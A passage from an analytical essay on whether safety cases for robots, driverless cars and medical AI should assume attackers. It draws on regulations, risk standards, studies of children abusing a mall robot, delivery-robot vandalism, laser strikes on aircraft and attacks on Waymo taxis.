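The guidance is also relevant to the X-ray classifier, whose best defence is that few people can reach its images. FDA describes hospital networks as inherently hostile and recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. If the supplier made that assumption, it could go further than the digital fingerprints Finlayson and colleagues suggest and have the classifier reject any image without a valid digital signature from the X-ray machine. The guidance is not binding, but a separate US law requires makers of connected devices to provide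 reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

### Malicious attempts under European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will soon apply to service robots. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. A recital limits their duty to proportionate measures that protect the product's safety.

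How much this requires depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. The annex with the safety requirements defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", but it doesn't define malicious attempts. A manufacturer could argue that an attack isn't reasonably foreseeable if nobody profits from it. An inspector could answer that it's predictable that teenagers in a mall will torment a robot. The wording also isn't limited to hacking, so putting a coat over a camera plausibly counts.

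The annex also requires manufacturers to estimate each risk from the severity and probability of the injury. For malicious attempts, a European robot maker must therefore estimate the kind of probability that FDA considers impossible to estimate.

A correction moved the date from which the Regulation applies from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Industry groups have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warned that people might interpret and apply some of the requirements differently. The proposal, as IBF Solutions describes it, was to delay the rules on corruption and on logging software changes until 11 December 2027, but not the clause on malicious attempts. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the Regulation's date.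 It also explained that a law in force since 27 July 2026 makes the Machinery Regulation, rather than the EU's AI Act, the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

EN 50742, a European standard meant to show manufacturers how to comply, is still a draft. *prEN 50742*, a course outline by the automation company Pilz, lists exposure, window of opportunity, attacker capability and attack potential as the factors in the standard's security level, but does not list motive. IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers may use IEC 62443 instead, so two makers of the same robot could comply with the same law even if only the one using IEC 62443 considered the attacker's motivation.

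The table compares the five main documents.

| Document | Motive | Capability | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30 | Yes, as intent and targeting | Yes | Yes, as a condition that raises or lowers likelihood | Yes |
| IEC 62443 | Yes, tied to skill and resources | Yes | Not in the definitions of the levels | Yes, when choosing a level |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Yes | Yes, as opportunity | Yes |
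| FDA guidance | No | Yes, within exploitability | Yes, with the network assumed hostile | Yes, as harm to patients |
| European Union Machinery Regulation | Not named, but may affect what is foreseeable | Not named | Partly, through rules on connected devices | Yes, as a hazardous situation |

### One attack, rated with and without motive

Suppose a teenager hangs a coat over the mall robot's camera, and the robot knocks over an elderly shopper, who breaks a hip. An analyst can rate this attack with the sample scales in the annexes to NIST SP 800-30, which include the attacker's motive, and with those in the annexes to ISO/SAE 21434, which leave it out. ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for road vehicles, but its arithmetic works for any machine.

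Under the NIST scheme, an analyst who judges motive by material gain finds none and rates the chance of an attack as very low. The chance that an attack would cause harm is high, and the guide's tables combine the two ratings into a low overall likelihood. A broken hip is a moderate impact because it is serious but not usually an immediate threat to life, so the resulting risk is low.

The attack takes seconds, needs no expertise or inside knowledge, and uses a coat. Under ISO/SAE 21434, it scores 1 point because the attacker has to be in the mall during opening hours. Any score up to 13 counts as highly feasible. If the attack causes a major injury, the risk is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

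Part of this difference comes from the scales themselves. The analyst can isolate the effect of motive by repeating the NIST rating on the assumption that somebody will almost certainly attempt an attack.

| Scheme | Chance that somebody tries | Injury | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, motive judged by gain | Very low | Moderate | Low |
| NIST, attempt assumed | Very high | Moderate | Moderate |
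| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not rated | Major | 4 out of 5 |

The operator would probably accept a low risk and rely on ordinary collision tests, in which the cameras work, but would have to reduce a risk rated 4 out of 5. For example, the robot could stop when its camera goes dark and carry a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and testers would repeat the collision tests with the camera covered.

However, the NIST scheme doesn't require the lower rating, which came from mistaking a lack of profit for a lack of intent. An analyst who knew that teenagers harass robots for fun could rate the chance of an attempt as high and would also arrive at a moderate risk.

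Ratings that depend on capability can also change quickly. An expert might need up to a month, some restricted information and special equipment to design a printed pattern that makes the robot's software overlook people. That attack would score 18 points, which makes it moderately feasible and the risk 3. If the expert then posts the pattern online, anyone can print it, so the score falls to 1, the same as for the coat, and the risk rises to 4. Testers therefore have to keep examining capability, even though it is easier to examine than motive.

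### Claims that no observation can refute

The main objection to always assuming an attacker is that no evidence could show the assumption to be wrong. An attack would confirm it, while the absence of one may only mean that the attack has not come yet. Herley uses this asymmetry to argue that claims about what security requires are unfalsifiable.

No observation can refute the claim that a robot is secure only if it has some protective measure X. To refute it, somebody would have to find a robot that is secure without X, but security concerns the future, and people can observe only that nothing bad has happened so far. Herley mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can reply that he has been lucky.

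Weaker wording doesn't make a security claim much easier to disprove. If an engineer claims only that X improves security, and robots with and without X turn out to have equally good records, the engineer can still defend X. X may help only in an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats help only if the ship sinks, or attackers may be using an easier route for now. There may also be too little data. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit. Herley also criticises the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because if no attack comes, one can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

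Under this view, protective measures accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's analysis of proofs explains why mistakes persist. A successful attack will show engineers that they overestimated its difficulty, but if they assume attackers have an ability that attackers lack, nothing will ever reveal the mistake.

Unlike the claim that somebody will attack, the claim that nobody will is falsifiable, because a single attack refutes it. No period without attacks can prove it, though. Either claim becomes testable when it includes a number and a time period. For example, "somebody will attack the robot within its first 1,000 operating hours" is false if those hours pass without an attack.

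Herley's argument is logically sound, but it weakens safety cases less than it weakens lists of compulsory measures. He accepts that claims of sufficiency are falsifiable, and a safety case claims that the existing protection is sufficient for this use in this place. One successful attack can refute that claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through such counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy. This would expose weak protection but would not remove the waste that worries Herley, because a measure that does nothing never produces a counterexample.

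### Letting the consequence set the effort

A defender of the security view can reply, more practically, that assuming an attacker doesn't require unlimited protection, because developers can scale protection to the worst harm an attacker could do. The motive then matters very little, and testers can check the claims about harm. For example, if the developer claims that the robot cannot seriously injure anyone even with its camera covered, testers can cover the camera, drive the robot into a crash-test dummy and measure the force.

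A moving machine's kinetic energy, ½mv², is a rough measure of the harm it could do. A 40 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 20 joules. A two-tonne taxi at 50 km/h carries about 193,000 joules, nearly ten thousand times as much. The robot's developer can therefore assume an attacker and still need only modest protection, mostly a low top speed and a soft bumper. A taxi can't have such a low top speed because it has to keep up with traffic to be useful.

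The developer must also consider where an attacker would choose to act. If somebody pushes the same robot off a balcony 4 metres above the ground floor, it lands with almost 1,600 joules, about 80 times its energy in normal driving. A barrier or a rule that keeps the robot away from the edge may do more for safety than any software improvement.

The FDA scales its expectations in a similar way. A simple thermometer with no connections may need only a few security controls. The manufacturer has to do much more if the thermometer controls a safety-critical process or a hospital connects it to a network. This partly answers the complaint that the security view treats everything alike. A manufacturer can judge from the consequences of an attack how much effort to put into defending against it, but not which of ten possible measures works. Herley suggests finding that out by stating the conditions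 under which a measure should make a visible difference. A robot company could fit the automatic stop to half its fleet, record every time somebody covers a camera, and compare injuries between the two halves. If there were enough incidents and the injuries were the same, the company would have grounds to remove the stop.

### What it costs to assume an attacker everywhere

Setting P(attempt) to 1 distorts comparisons between risks. If somebody would try a certain attack once in 1,000 days, the assumption overstates the daily risk a thousandfold. This may not matter when an engineer considers that attack alone, but a company with a fixed safety budget also has to consider accidental failures. Money spent defending against an attack that almost never happens can't be spent on fixing, say, the blind spot that makes the robot bump into wheelchairs every week.

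Measures that are sensible individually can also add up to an impossible demand. Using a different password for every account protects the others when one leaks. Herley cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords means memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. He also cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most. Most users seem to ignore long lists of advice that aren't ranked by importance.

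The burden of assuming an attacker depends on whether a security measure takes work once or every day. Herley is fairly relaxed about unnecessary mathematical proofs of security, since most of the work is done at the start, and much more critical of measures that take up people's time for as long as the system runs. Making the mall robot stop when its camera goes dark is a cheap design change, but having an employee follow the robot around to protect it would cost more than the robot saves.

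Small manufacturers can least afford unnecessary security analysis. The European Union puts the share of small and medium-sized companies in the machinery sector at about 98%. According to KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, the draft standard EN 50742 has to suit all their products, from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools and lifting platforms. The maker of a screwdriver without a radio or a data port should be able to finish the analysis in an afternoon. If the standard requires a full study of attackers anyway, the company will have to pay for it without making anyone safer.

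Protection can also create new dangers, so the FDA wants manufacturers to check that a security measure doesn't introduce a safety risk, or the reverse. A mall robot that stops whenever its camera goes dark is less likely to hit people, but anyone can reliably stop it by covering the camera. That is a nuisance in a mall, but if a taxi stops in fast traffic because its camera goes dark, the measure meant to protect pedestrians may cause a rear-end collision.

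## The view that people attack without material gain

Researchers who study how people behave around robots doubt the no-attacker assumption because they have repeatedly watched people with nothing to gain attack robots. They call this robot abuse, a term that covers persistent blocking and insults as well as kicks and punches.

### A robot in an Osaka shopping mall

Much of the detailed evidence comes from a shopping mall in Osaka, where Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent out a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that when somebody blocked its path, the robot politely asked them to move and went the other way if they didn't. Children began blocking it deliberately, especially in groups with no adult around, and some went on to kick, punch and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and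 on a couple of occasions a child beat its head with a bottle. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* adds that children surrounded the robot so it couldn't leave, bent its joints and covered its visual sensors, so testing a mall robot with its cameras covered simulates something children have already done.

Brščić's team used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs. The robot estimated the risk from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the place was and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children. If the risk was high, it headed for a busier area or a taller person. In the real mall, this routine reduced the abuse. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the routine also took the robot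 away from its work. A child who only wanted to stop the robot therefore still succeeded.

None of these predictors involves material gain. The absence of adults partly explains why children attacked the robot at some moments and not at others. Gain can't explain this, because no child ever stood to gain anything.

Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged 5 to 9, who had seriously abused the robot, including physically. Most did it because they were curious about how it would react or because they enjoyed it. About 74% described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. This gives designers reason to doubt that a friendly, lifelike robot will bring out people's sympathy. But the team interviewed only children who had attacked the robot, and the well-behaved children may have found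 it just as human-like. With 23 interviews, the true share of such attackers who see the robot as human-like could also plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 87%.

### How one child's abuse leads to another's

Children rarely start by punching. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, an extended version of a 2020 conference paper, followed nine children from their first sight of a robot to the moment they left it. The researchers distinguished four stages and found that other children's behaviour encouraged each one:

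1. A child approaches the robot, more often when other children are already there.
2. The child abuses it mildly, more often after another child has done so.
3. The child attacks it physically, again more often after seeing another child do it.
4. The attack becomes severe, especially when others join in or cheer.

They then checked this pattern against larger samples. The first three steps held among 522 children who visited the area over 12 hours, and the last held among 363 children who physically abused the robot over 40 hours. The second sample averages about nine physical attackers an hour, so if children arrived at the same rate in both samples, roughly one visitor in five attacked the robot physically. The study shows only correlations, and some of what looks like copying could instead be rowdy children going around with rowdy friends.

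Copying would still matter to anyone counting attacks, because it makes a first year without any much weaker evidence of safety. At one attack per million visits, the operator of the mall with 7.3 million visits a year should expect 7.3 attacks a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^−7.3, or about 0.07%. If each first attack draws in others, so that attacks come in groups of five on average, the operator should expect the same number of attacks but only 1.46 groups a year, and the chance of a year without any rises to e^−1.46, or about 23%.

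### Discouraging attackers

Since a group of children is hard to stop once it has started, Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to discourage the first child. They had a robot express three kinds of anger and tested each on children in a laboratory. When scolding, the robot lectured the child. In "quiet" anger, it looked down and spoke in a louder, deeper voice than usual. When furious, it turned from side to side, swung its arm and shouted things like "Get out of the way, now!" Only the furious behavior reduced how often children obstructed the robot.

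The robot's anger was a score from 0 to 100. It rose by 2 points for every second that a child blocked the robot and fell by half a point for every second that the path was clear. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95, so a child starting from a score of 0 had to block the robot for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger.

This may not work as well in a mall, where children come in groups. Many of the children in Osaka wanted to see a reaction, and a robot that spins and shouts gives them an entertaining one. An experimental robot called Shelly instead draws its head and limbs into a shell for a while, which reduced abuse in an early trial without making children lose interest. The two results suggest that how fun the reaction is matters more than whether the robot reacts.

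Adult bystanders tend to help a robot without confronting its attacker. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues put 48 adults, one at a time, in a room with a small toy robot and a man who pretended to be another participant. He insulted the robot and eventually knocked it over. Forty-five of the adults set it upright again, seven of them only after he had left. Just over half of the 48 said something to discourage him, but nobody told him outright to stop.

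General goodwill also can't protect a robot from the few people who don't share it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) describes hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands with the help of strangers and won many fans. Somebody beheaded it in Philadelphia in 2015.

### Delivery robots on city pavements

Uber Eats introduced a fleet of Avride delivery robots in Philadelphia in March 2026. According to the Inquirer, somebody kicked one over around midnight when it had been in the city for 18 days. Two weeks earlier, a pedestrian had sat on a robot while it was making a delivery, and somebody else had scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it.

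In October, police in the same city arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that she regularly stood in front of the robots and intended to continue. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a peaceful stand against the machines taking over her neighbourhood. She is an attacker in the sense used here because she deliberately obstructs the robots, although she poses little safety risk.

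Some companies have given figures for how common attacks are, which anecdotes like these don't reveal. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, says people kicked, rode or defaced its robots on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. Briefly's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* relays a higher figure for Kiwibot, an earlier service on a university campus, where about 1,600 of the first 80,000 deliveries (2%) involved vandalism.

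Kashani has also said that only 11 of 10,000 recent deliveries failed to arrive for any reason, including human interference. Both of his figures can be true, because Serve builds its robots to survive being kicked over, so a robot can be attacked and still complete its delivery. A company that counts only failed deliveries could therefore miss most of the attacks.

Theft of delivery robots seems to be much rarer than vandalism, even though Avride's robots, for example, cost about $10,000 each and carry somebody's meal. Ahti Heinla, the chief executive of Starship, has said that nobody had stolen one of its robots in more than nine million deliveries. If deliveries are independent, that puts the theft rate below 1 in 3 million with 95% confidence. Starship has since passed 10 million deliveries with a fleet of over 3,000 robots (Starship Technologies, *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream*,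 2026). Coco Robotics has also reported no thefts. The view that people attack for gain explains the lack of thefts well, since a stolen delivery robot is presumably easy to track and hard to sell, but it doesn't help predict why people kick the robots.

### Lasers aimed at aircraft

Company figures on vandalism are patchy and recent, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has counted a comparable attack since 2010. People on the ground shine laser pointers at aircraft, which can dazzle the pilots. Pilots reported 10,994 strikes in 2025, about 30 a day, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). Offenders risk five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Under Herley's inequality, which he intended only for criminals who want money, an attack with those penalties and no material gain should never happen.

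FAA investigator Montana Alexander says the offenders in his Texas laser cases are often men in their 30s or 40s, and that alcohol or drugs are frequently involved. Others are younger men who have just acquired a laser pointer and are curious about what it can do. A man who targeted police aircraft during protests in Milwaukee said he had been bored. One exception was a suspected smuggler who pointed a laser at a Texas police pilot on a drug patrol at the Mexican border, and who had an obvious material reason to distract him.

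There were more than 17 million flights in the United States in 2025 (FAA, 2026), so there was about one reported strike for every 1,550 flights. The table compares this with the two delivery services.

| Target | Hostile acts | Exposure | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot, early campus service | About 1,600 | 80,000 deliveries | 200 |
| Serve robots | Fewer than 1,000 | 100,000 trips | Under 100 |
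| Aircraft in the US, 2025 | 10,994 | Over 17 million flights | Under 6.5 |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because a delivery takes a robot past many people at arm's length, while an aircraft is within range of a laser pointer for a few minutes. The laser strikes also required few people. Even if a different person carried out each one, only about 1 American in 30,000 took part.

The number of laser strikes on aircraft fell from 7,398 in 2016 to 5,663 in 2018, a drop that FAA's *Outreach Helps Bring Laser Strike Numbers Down* (2019) credited to public awareness. By 2023 it had more than doubled to 13,304, the highest on record according to Newsday (2025), before falling again. Hardly anyone stood to gain from a strike in any of those years, so something else must have changed, such as how many lasers people owned, how willing they were to misuse them or how readily pilots reported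 strikes.

### Which motives, and under what conditions

The evidence supports at least five non-material motives:

- Curiosity led children to provoke Robovie to see how it would react, and leads some young men to try a new laser pointer on an aircraft.
- Amusement was the other main reason the children in Osaka gave, and the bored man in Milwaukee was perhaps looking for the same thing.
- Some people attack to join in or to impress others. Children report peer pressure as a reason, and their attacks become worse when others cheer.
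- Anger seems to lie behind some attacks by adults. Tan and colleagues cite a man who kicked and damaged a robot in a Japanese shop, reportedly in a drunken rage.
- Protest is Marvin's reason for blocking delivery robots.

The evidence is strongest for curiosity and amusement, because researchers asked the attackers why they did it. News reports often leave the motive unclear, and several of these motives could explain the midnight kick in Philadelphia. The same motives lead people to prank chatbots and obstruct driverless cars.

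Abuse is most clearly linked to groups of children and the absence of adults, and the escape routine worked by moving the robot towards adults and crowds. Crowds don't always help, though, because an audience of other children made the abuse worse. Alcohol appears in the FAA's account and in reports of attacks on robots, and somebody kicked the Philadelphia robot when it was still out two hours after its scheduled finish. A company may avoid some attacks, without any engineering work, by running its robots only in the daytime. Coco's operations manager told Semafor that the alarm on its robots tends to deter tampering, but gave no figures.

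Anonymity probably helps attackers, but the evidence is less direct. Someone with a laser pointer is far away and hard to find. Alexander says that helicopter crews identify the offender in 95% of his team's cases because they have equipment for locating people on the ground. But Marvin acts openly, and the threat of being identified may not deter a protester who wants people to know what she is doing.

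Few of these conditions apply to the X-ray classifier. Passing teenagers can't reach it, there is no audience, and a wrong reading isn't amusing to watch. The staff who handle the images also know that the hospital can trace what they do. A resentful employee could still tamper with the images, but on this evidence the classifier's developer has much better reason to expect few attacks for fun than the robot's developer does.

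### When amusement counts as a benefit

If enjoyment counted as a benefit, any deliberate attack would make "nobody benefits" false, because the attacker presumably wanted something from it, if only satisfaction. The developer could then test the claim only by waiting for an attack. A company can also make the opposite mistake and preserve its claim by deciding after each incident that it was horseplay, not a real attack.

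A developer can avoid both problems by defining "benefit" and "attack" before deployment. A benefit is a material gain. An attack is an act that an observer can recognise without knowing the motive, such as covering a sensor, striking the robot or standing in its way for 30 seconds after it has asked to pass. The developer will still have to decide some cases individually. For example, kicking a robot for a video that earns advertising money brings a material gain, but doing it only to make friends laugh does not.

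With these definitions, evidence could show that the gain view is false. A developer might claim that where nobody can gain materially, people will attack the robot less than once in 1,000 operating hours. But 363 people physically attacked the robot that Yamada and colleagues studied in 40 hours, or about 9,000 per 1,000 hours, which is thousands of times the claimed limit. The claim might hold in an office where everyone knows everyone else.

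The view that people attack for other reasons also needs a test, because otherwise any attack without a profit seems to confirm it. Its supporters can make it testable by saying in advance which conditions should change the rate of attacks. For example, if drunkenness and groups of friends lead to attacks on delivery robots, attacks should be more frequent late in the evening, even though the robot and the meal inside are worth no more than at noon. A delivery company could check this by comparing attacks per trip at different hours. Equal rates would be evidence against that explanation.

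### Danger to people and damage to property

Most abuse of robots injures nobody. Graffiti costs money to clean, and tipping over a delivery robot delays the food it carries. Kicking a robot or bending its joints can damage it without endangering anyone nearby.

Some attacks could injure people, however. Nishiwaki and colleagues warn that a robot could fall on someone after a hard push. A tipped-over robot is also an obstacle, and city records that the Chicago Tribune (2026) examined list three Serve robots "flipped" in one month. In an accident with no attacker involved, a man in Chicago said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim. Covering a robot's sensors is more worrying than kicking it, because if the robot keeps moving, it may hit a bystander.

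The laser figures show that an attacker's motive is a poor guide to the danger. Someone idly trying out a new pointer can temporarily blind a pilot carrying hundreds of passengers. The FAA's total of injuries since 2010 rose from 328 in March 2025 to 337 in February 2026, or about one new injury for every thousand strikes between those dates. Few strikes injure anyone, but a crash could kill everyone on board.

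A safety case should therefore keep a separate count of the attacks that could have injured somebody. If it mixes graffiti with covered sensors, the total will exaggerate the danger. If it leaves out an attack because only the robot was damaged, it may miss a warning, since a child who covers a stationary robot's camera could do the same when the robot is moving through a crowd.

### Which attacks get studied and reported

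Kanda (2023) notes in *Moral interaction for social robots* that most people have received such robots well and only some bully them. Researchers who want to understand abuse work where it happens, and the Osaka experiment had almost everything needed to produce abuse. The robot was human-like, gave way when people blocked it, and moved among unsupervised children. Such studies probably find higher rates of abuse than an ordinary service robot would face in a place with few children.

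News coverage has a similar bias, since deliveries that go well don't make the news. Coverage also depends on luck. People know about the midnight kick in Philadelphia because a karaoke trolley with security cameras was passing.

Company figures, by contrast, probably undercount attacks. Operators want to reassure investors and city councils, and some do little to find out about attacks. Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous, so police records will miss most attacks on its robots. Heinla has said that Starship doesn't track human interference as a major metric because it is so rare, but a company that doesn't track it closely is poorly placed to know how rare it is. The count of laser strikes is more trustworthy because the pilots who report them have no product to defend, though it still misses strikes that pilots don't notice or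 don't report.

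## How often driverless cars are attacked

People have attacked driverless cars in at least five American cities since 2018, so the no-attacker assumption is false for the industry. It may still be nearly true for one car on one day, so whether a safety case can rely on it depends on how often attacks happen. Almost every documented attack involves Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company.

### Eight years of incidents

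Waymo's early test vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, usually had a human safety driver on board. By late 2018 the city's police had recorded more than 20 incidents involving the vans, including a slashed tyre and a man who pointed a gun, according to the Arizona Republic. Voice Media Group, which publishes the Phoenix New Times, describes police reports about a man in a white PT Cruiser who harassed a Waymo in Tempe and two more in Chandler a week later. He made faces at the vans, had trouble staying in his lane and swerved into another lane "without regard for other traffic". In 2020 several people threw eggs at the vans, and one man followed them in his car all day to egg more of them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021).

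In San Francisco, activists stopped driverless taxis in July 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Early in 2024, a crowd in Chinatown vandalised a stopped Waymo and set it on fire, KQED reports. The San Francisco District Attorney charged one man with vandalising Waymos on 17 occasions between 24 and 26 June 2024. He pleaded not guilty to slashing the tyres, according to IoT World Today's *17 Self-Driving Taxis Vandalized, Alleged Tire Slasher Charged*. In August 2025, the same office charged another man over four incidents in the South of Market district, as it announced in *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

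In June 2025, people in Los Angeles climbed on Waymos, smashed their windscreens and burned them during protests over immigration raids. Fortune (2025) reports that the passengers had already got out and that no riders or employees were hurt. Police told people to keep away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases such as hydrogen fluoride.

Late at night on 9 May 2026, two men in San Francisco stopped a Waymo, smashed its windows and climbed on it before Sherman Watson, who was in the front passenger seat, could get out. He thought they would kill him. The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Two months later, police in Los Angeles arrested a man on suspicion of attacking a Waymo in the middle of a Saturday afternoon, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports. Waymo opened in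 Denver in September 2026, and by late November it had counted at least 30 incidents of people throwing eggs at its taxis there.

### What anyone knows about the motives

The cone protesters' group, Safe Street Rebel, announced a "Week of Cone" before a state regulator voted on whether to allow more driverless taxis. In the video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group complained that the taxis block buses and emergency vehicles and called them a surveillance nightmare. One organiser told Wyoming Public Media (2023) that cones made "a funny image that could captivate people", so the protest was partly a joke, and nobody in the group stood to make money from it.

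Observers can only guess at the motives for most of the other attacks from the circumstances. Gizmodo describes young people leaping off a stopped, empty Waymo in the Bay Area, one of them with a backflip, apparently for fun. In July 2022, a crowd jumped on a Waymo and spray-painted it shortly after an annual skateboarding event, according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*. The Los Angeles fires happened during a protest about immigration raids, but people may have burned the taxis because they disliked Waymo, because they were angry at the authorities or just because the empty cars were there.

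The table separates what somebody has established from what observers infer.

| Incidents | Attacks | Motive established | Motive inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, to late 2018 | Over 20 | Mostly none | Hostility to the tests |
| Cone protest, San Francisco, 2023 | No count | Protest, with some humour | None needed |
| Chinatown fire, 2024 | 1 | None | Anger at driverless taxis |
| Tyre slashings, San Francisco, 2024 | 17 charged | None | Hostility to Waymo |
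| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Several cars | None | Protest or anger |
| South of Market, 2025 | 4 charged | None | None |
| Attack on Watson's taxi, 2026 | 1 | None | None |
| East Hollywood, 2026 | 1 | None | None |
| Denver, 2026 | At least 30 | None | Anger, or loyalty to a rival trade |

These cases give little evidence that attackers want money, but they don't rule it out, because a prosecutor who charges somebody with vandalism has to show who did the damage and how much it cost, but doesn't have to show a motive.

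### A possible beneficiary in Denver

The Denver eggings may have had a material motive, although they first looked like the work of someone bored or angry. According to witnesses and camera footage, a bearded man with a ponytail pulls up in front of a Waymo in a silver Toyota Corolla, sets traffic cones around the Waymo so that it can't leave, and throws eggs. Police traced the Corolla to a fleet "able to be leased for Lyft drivers", according to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Lyft competes directly with Waymo and could gain a competitive advantage from the attacks.

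The car's registration is the only established fact. Police have not identified the man, so nobody knows whether he drives for Lyft or was only using the car. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, calls his motives "hazy" but suggests that he may resent driverless taxis. Carter (2026), in *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, thinks he is angry at Waymo in general. There is no evidence that Lyft or the leasing company was involved.

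Even if the egg thrower drives for Lyft, he can hardly be doing it for profit. Suppose an egged taxi misses 20 rides while staff clean it, and 1,000 human drivers, including him, split those rides equally. He would gain a fiftieth of a fare, less than the eggs cost. If he is defending his livelihood, resentment explains his behaviour much better than Herley's inequality does, because people can be angry about losing money without expecting an attack to earn any back.

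Before the launch, Waymo could have claimed in a safety case for Denver that no passer-by gains when a taxi stops. The launch made that claim doubtful because it gave everyone in the city who drove passengers for a living a new competitor. Waymo could have foreseen this by asking whose income its taxis would reduce, as well as who could profit from a single failure. Instead, nobody identified a possible beneficiary until someone looked up a number plate after repeated attacks.

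The attacker has also risked little so far. A spokesman for the Denver prosecutors said they did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but they are still looking for a legal way to stop him. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Waymo says there is damage because it has to take egged cars out of service, and it puts the cleaning at up to $2,000. If that is the total for 30 eggings, as Tangermann's account suggests, each one cost the company up to about $67.

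### How stopping gives a stranger control

The Denver man needs no technical skill to hold the taxi in place because it is designed to avoid hitting people. A driverless car predicts where nearby people and objects will go, and it stops and waits if it can't find a path that avoids them all. It usually can't reliably tell whether a person in its path is lost, drunk or hostile, so anyone who stays in front of it keeps it there. If the car remains stuck, remote staff can advise it, but they also have to avoid injuring whoever is in the way.

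In August 2026, a reporter for Axios (2026) was riding in a Waymo in Denver when a pedestrian stopped the car without meaning to. She seemed about to cross the road, away from any crosswalk, so the car waited for her. She waved it on twice, but it did not move, and eventually she threw up her hands and crossed.

The two men who attacked Watson's taxi exploited the same caution in the car. One of them held the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. Watson asked remote support to move it, but they declined, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Barmann adds that Watson couldn't sound the horn. Remote staff presumably feared the car would injure the man holding it, but their refusal left Watson among breaking glass. He reported a possible cut and later sought therapy.

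A driver on board has more options. In the July 2022 attack, an employee was driving the Waymo in manual mode and eventually steered it safely out of the crowd. A remote operator might do the same when there is clear space behind the car. But there is no simple fix, because a taxi that will push past a man gripping its bumper may also push past a child who has fallen against it.

This weakness is unusually hard to fix. Standing in front of a car to stop it has all the properties that worried Goodfellow in an error, since it is easy to discover, works every time and carries over to other makes, but the car is doing what its designers intended. More accurate perception would not help, because the car has already correctly detected the person.

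### Pedestrians who gain without malice

Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, predicted that ordinary pedestrians would take advantage of this. He makes the argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of a paper from a 2018 issue of the *Journal of Planning Education and Research*. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Stepping onto a crossing as a car approaches is a similar game. Today the pedestrian nearly always gives way, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

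A short calculation shows why a driverless car changes the outcome. Let B be the benefit of crossing first, L the loss from being hit, and q the chance that the car fails to give way. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − q)B > qL, or equivalently q < B/(B + L)

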